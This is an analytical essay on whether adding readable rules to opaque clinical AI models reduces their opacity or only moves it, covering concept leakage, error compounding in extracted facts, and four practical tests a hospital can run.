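These F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because half the test patients had the condition and a program that declared everyone ill would score 0.667. Of the seven language-model configurations tested, GPT-5.5 wrote the depression rules with the highest F1, 0.664. Those rules identified 89.9% of the patients with depression but correctly cleared only 19.2% of those without it, for an accuracy of about 55%. A hospital could discover this quickly because the rules are readable and anyone can run them, but it would have to look beyond the F1 score.

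The hospital can follow every step from a patient's values to the result, so the program has no inference opacity unless it grows too long to read. The remaining opacity is in how the rules were created. Each branch has a comment giving a reason, but the language model wrote the comments too, and the automatic checks cover things like syntax, not whether the reasons are medically sound. MYCIN's rules also left out their justifications, but someone could ask the experts who wrote the rules.

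### The relocation argument

Since an opaque step survives in all four designs, a critic could object to the whole idea of adding rules:

1. A person understands a recommendation only if they understand every step that can change it.
2. When developers add rules to an opaque model, the opaque step remains and can still change the recommendation.
3. Therefore nobody understands the recommendation.

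The argument is strong against a guardrail that lets most recommendations through, but weak against rules that a language model wrote in advance, because the model doesn't run when a patient is assessed and so can't change that patient's result. For designs in between, both premises need qualifying.

### Results that people can check

People don't need to understand how a step works if they can check its result. Suppose a language model reads a note and extracts a creatinine level (a measure of kidney function) of 2.1 mg/dL. Nobody can follow how the model processed the sentence, but a doctor can check the value against the laboratory record.

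A doctor can't check a predicted sepsis risk of 40% against one patient's diagnosis, because the patient either has sepsis or doesn't, and 40% is compatible with either result. A hospital can test the model's calibration across many patients, but the doctor still won't know from that whether this patient has sepsis.

The critic could reply that the doctor has verified the creatinine value without understanding where it came from. This preserves the critic's premise, but the conclusion is then no longer a concern, because a doctor who has confirmed every fact and can read and assess the rules that use them has what they need to judge the recommendation.

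Some errors are easier to check for than others. A doctor can confirm a symptom in the model's output by finding it in the note, but to confirm that the model missed nothing, the doctor has to read the entire note, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

In *NeRD*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much correcting a model's intermediate results improves its diagnoses. They used logical rules to write training examples for a model that diagnoses skin lesions from images. For each image, the model names about six features, such as an irregular pigment pattern, and then gives a diagnosis. On 395 test images, it was right 80.8% of the time. The researchers took the 73 cases in which both the diagnosis and at least one feature were wrong, replaced the wrong features with the correct ones, and ran the model again. Correcting an average of only 2.3 features per case raised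 overall accuracy to 85.8%.

That is about 20 more correct diagnoses, but about 53 of the 73 stayed wrong after every incorrect feature the model had listed was corrected. Either those features weren't enough to determine the diagnosis or the model didn't use them properly. Either way, a clinician who checked them all would have been misled. The researchers also had the advantage of knowing in advance which diagnoses were wrong, which a clinician wouldn't have.

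### Limits that hold whatever the model does

The other premise, that the opaque step can still change the recommendation, is false wherever a rule fixes the result. If a rule caps a dose at 10 mg, the software can't recommend 50 mg, whatever the model outputs.

Suppose a million-parameter network estimates the risk for the invented alert, and the hospital adds two rules. The alert must appear if a patient has both high lactate and low blood pressure, and must not appear if the patient has neither. In the group of 100 patients used earlier, 10 have both findings and 60 have neither, so the rules decide for 70 patients and the network affects only the 30 with one finding. The relocation argument fails for the 70 and applies in full to the 30, and the hospital knows in advance which patients are in each group.

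A rule applied to a model's output doesn't necessarily limit the model. Decision2Care's 0.5 threshold for ordering tests is easy to understand, but it rules out neither result, because the model's probability can fall on either side of it.

Real limits also fail to stop some errors. A 10 mg cap won't stop a system from recommending 9 mg for a patient who should get 2 mg. An allergy rule can't block penicillin if nobody recorded the allergy, and a changed drug code can disable a sound rule for years, as the amiodarone alert showed.

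### Flawless traces built on wrong facts

When a model extracts facts for rules, small error rates add up. Suppose the rules need eight facts, each of them is 97% reliable, and the errors are independent. The probability that all eight are right is

0.97⁸ ≈ 0.78

so 22 of every 100 patients get a recommendation that rests on at least one wrong fact. If the errors tend to occur together, for instance in badly written notes, fewer patients are affected, but never fewer than 3 in 100.

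The trace looks flawless for all 100 patients. The system applies the rules correctly to whatever facts it receives, so a misread note leads to a logical argument for the wrong conclusion. A clinician can't tell the 22 from the 78 by reading the traces, and may well check less carefully because they look orderly.

Actual reliability varies a great deal. At the error rates Fan and colleagues report, eight symptoms would all be right for 90% to 95% of patients. Of the features Yang and colleagues' model named, 94.1% were right on one set of skin images, but only 76.8% on the other. If the model named six features per case and its errors were independent, all six would be right in about 69% of cases on the first set and 21% on the second.

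A wrong fact doesn't always change the outcome. Suppose a language model extracts each of the two findings for the invented alert correctly 97% of the time. Of 1,000 patients, about 59 would have at least one wrong finding, but the alert would be wrong for only about 15, missing 6 who have both findings and appearing for 9 who don't. It would appear for about 103 patients in total, so roughly one alert in eleven would cite a finding the patient doesn't have.

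### Hidden information in readable concepts

Even if a doctor confirms every fact in a trace, the recommendation may depend on something else. Research on concept bottleneck models shows how this can happen. Such a model has two parts. One network, *g*, converts the input *x* into concepts that people understand, and a second part, *f*, uses those concepts to make the prediction:

prediction = *f*(*g*(*x*))

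According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), the final output is supposed to depend on the input only through the predicted concepts. If it does, a radiologist can read the concepts, correct a wrong one, and see the prediction change.

But a concept's value is usually a number between 0 and 1, which can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose a network computes a value for "high lactate" from a patient's notes. During training, it could learn to assign 0.90 to most patients with high lactate and 0.95 to those whose notes suggest that a doctor already suspects sepsis. A reader would see "high lactate" in both cases, but the second part of the model could use the difference.

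Researchers call this concept leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. The model may learn to encode information about spread in the value for tumour grade. If a doctor then corrects the grade, the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to grade. Concept leakage is different from the leakage an input audit looks for, in which a variable gives away the outcome, but a model can have both.

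They define the problem with mutual information, *I*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Information about the outcome has leaked into a concept if

*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

where *C* is the true concept, *Ĉ* is the model's value for it, and *Y* is the outcome. In words, the model's value for tumour grade reveals more about the right treatment than the actual grade does. Information about one concept can leak into another in the same way.

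How much leaks depends on the training. Developers often train both parts together by minimising

λ × (error on the concepts) + (error on the outcome)

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. Parisini and colleagues tried this on an artificial task with two concepts, in which the outcome was positive if either was present. With λ at 0.01, the model's value for the first concept followed the outcome more closely than it followed the concept itself.

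Developers can prevent concept leakage by training the two parts separately and passing only a yes or no between them. When they don't, *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts. For the invented alert, no combination of lactate and blood pressure gives a risk above 50%, so the most accurate yes-or-no prediction from these two findings is that nobody has sepsis, which is right for 89% of patients. If a model that supposedly uses only those findings is right for 93%, it must be using other information. But the measure can miss leakage, because the model's mistakes about the concepts can cancel out the accuracy gained from the hidden information.

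Some systems don't have a bottleneck. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Explanation Alignment for Medical Classification*, Hu, Lai and colleagues (2024) built a model for medical images that displays logical rules. One example rule diagnoses COVID when the lungs show hazy patches but not a more solid kind of shadow. But the layer that makes the final diagnosis also receives the features of the original image, because this improves accuracy. Even a medically sound rule may therefore not be what produced the diagnosis.

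### A defence of concept leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is benign and often necessary, because lists of concepts are rarely complete. A model that has to recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales can do well only if the missing information gets through some other way. In tests on bird photographs, short concept lists reduced accuracy more in models that restrict leakage. The paper also points out that when the list is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. It proposes training models to perform well once someone has corrected all the concepts, so that they can use extra information and still respond properly to corrections.

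This is a good argument about accuracy, and a model that improves when doctors correct it is clearly worth having. But such a model is less helpful to a doctor who relies on the list of concepts to judge one recommendation. In the cancer example, the doctor can confirm the tumour grade and still not know that the recommendation depends on whether the cancer has spread. Where a scan result is available, it would be better to add spread to the list so that the doctor can check it too. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can interfere with corrections when new data differ from the training data, which is a concern for a model that moves to another hospital.

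### Four practical tests

A hospital can find out whether rules have reduced a system's opacity or only moved it without settling what "understanding" means.

| Question | What to do | Result that suggests relocation |
|---|---|---|
| Can people check the intermediate result? | Ask clinicians to compare a sample with the original records, and time them | They can't tell whether it is right, or checking takes as long as doing the work themselves |
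| Does the decision depend on the model only through that result? | Keep the readable facts the same and change the rest of the input | The recommendation changes |
| How many cases do the rules decide? | For each patient, replace the model's output with every other value it could have | The recommendation changes for most patients |
| Do reviewers find more errors? | Plant errors, and compare reviewers who see the rules with reviewers who don't | They find no more than before |

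Fan and colleagues' system would probably pass the first test for symptoms but fail it for weights. It could also fail the second test, because the weights depend partly on how the whole note compares with past cases. Rewriting an irrelevant part of the note could therefore change the ranking of diagnoses without changing the list of symptoms. Hu and colleagues' model is likely to fail the second test too, since image features reach the final layer directly. Rules like those in *Medical Heuristic Learning* pass it automatically because no model is running.

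The third test gives 70% for the invented alert with its two added rules. That percentage alone can mislead, because rules tend to settle the obvious cases. If the 30 patients left to the network include most of the ones doctors are unsure about, the rules have made the system easier to understand mainly in the cases where doctors least need an explanation.

Hardly anyone has run the fourth test. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviewed 273 studies that combined symbolic methods with deep learning and found that few involved human subjects. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field should judge its work by the decisions it makes possible, not only by how well it explains a model. For an added rule layer, the most important of these is a reviewer's decision to reject a bad recommendation.

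The closest studies don't settle whether added rules reduce opacity or move it. Yang and colleagues showed five dermatology-trained experts written lists of features without the images, and the experts judged the lesions more accurately from these lists than from those of two other methods. But the lists came from training cases, and the method had chosen features to support the correct diagnosis, so the experts never saw a persuasive list for a wrong one. Das and colleagues planted 450 errors, and their checking software caught all of them. But these were faults that software can find without a clinician, such as a rule that doesn't exist or a fact that contradicts the engine's own data. The software would not have caught a value that was already wrong when it entered the engine.

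In a proper test, researchers would plant misread facts, faulty rules and bad model estimates, then report separately how often reviewers catch each. Reviewers with a readable trace and access to the patient's record should catch more of the misread facts and perhaps more of the faulty rules, but there is little reason to expect them to catch more of the bad estimates.
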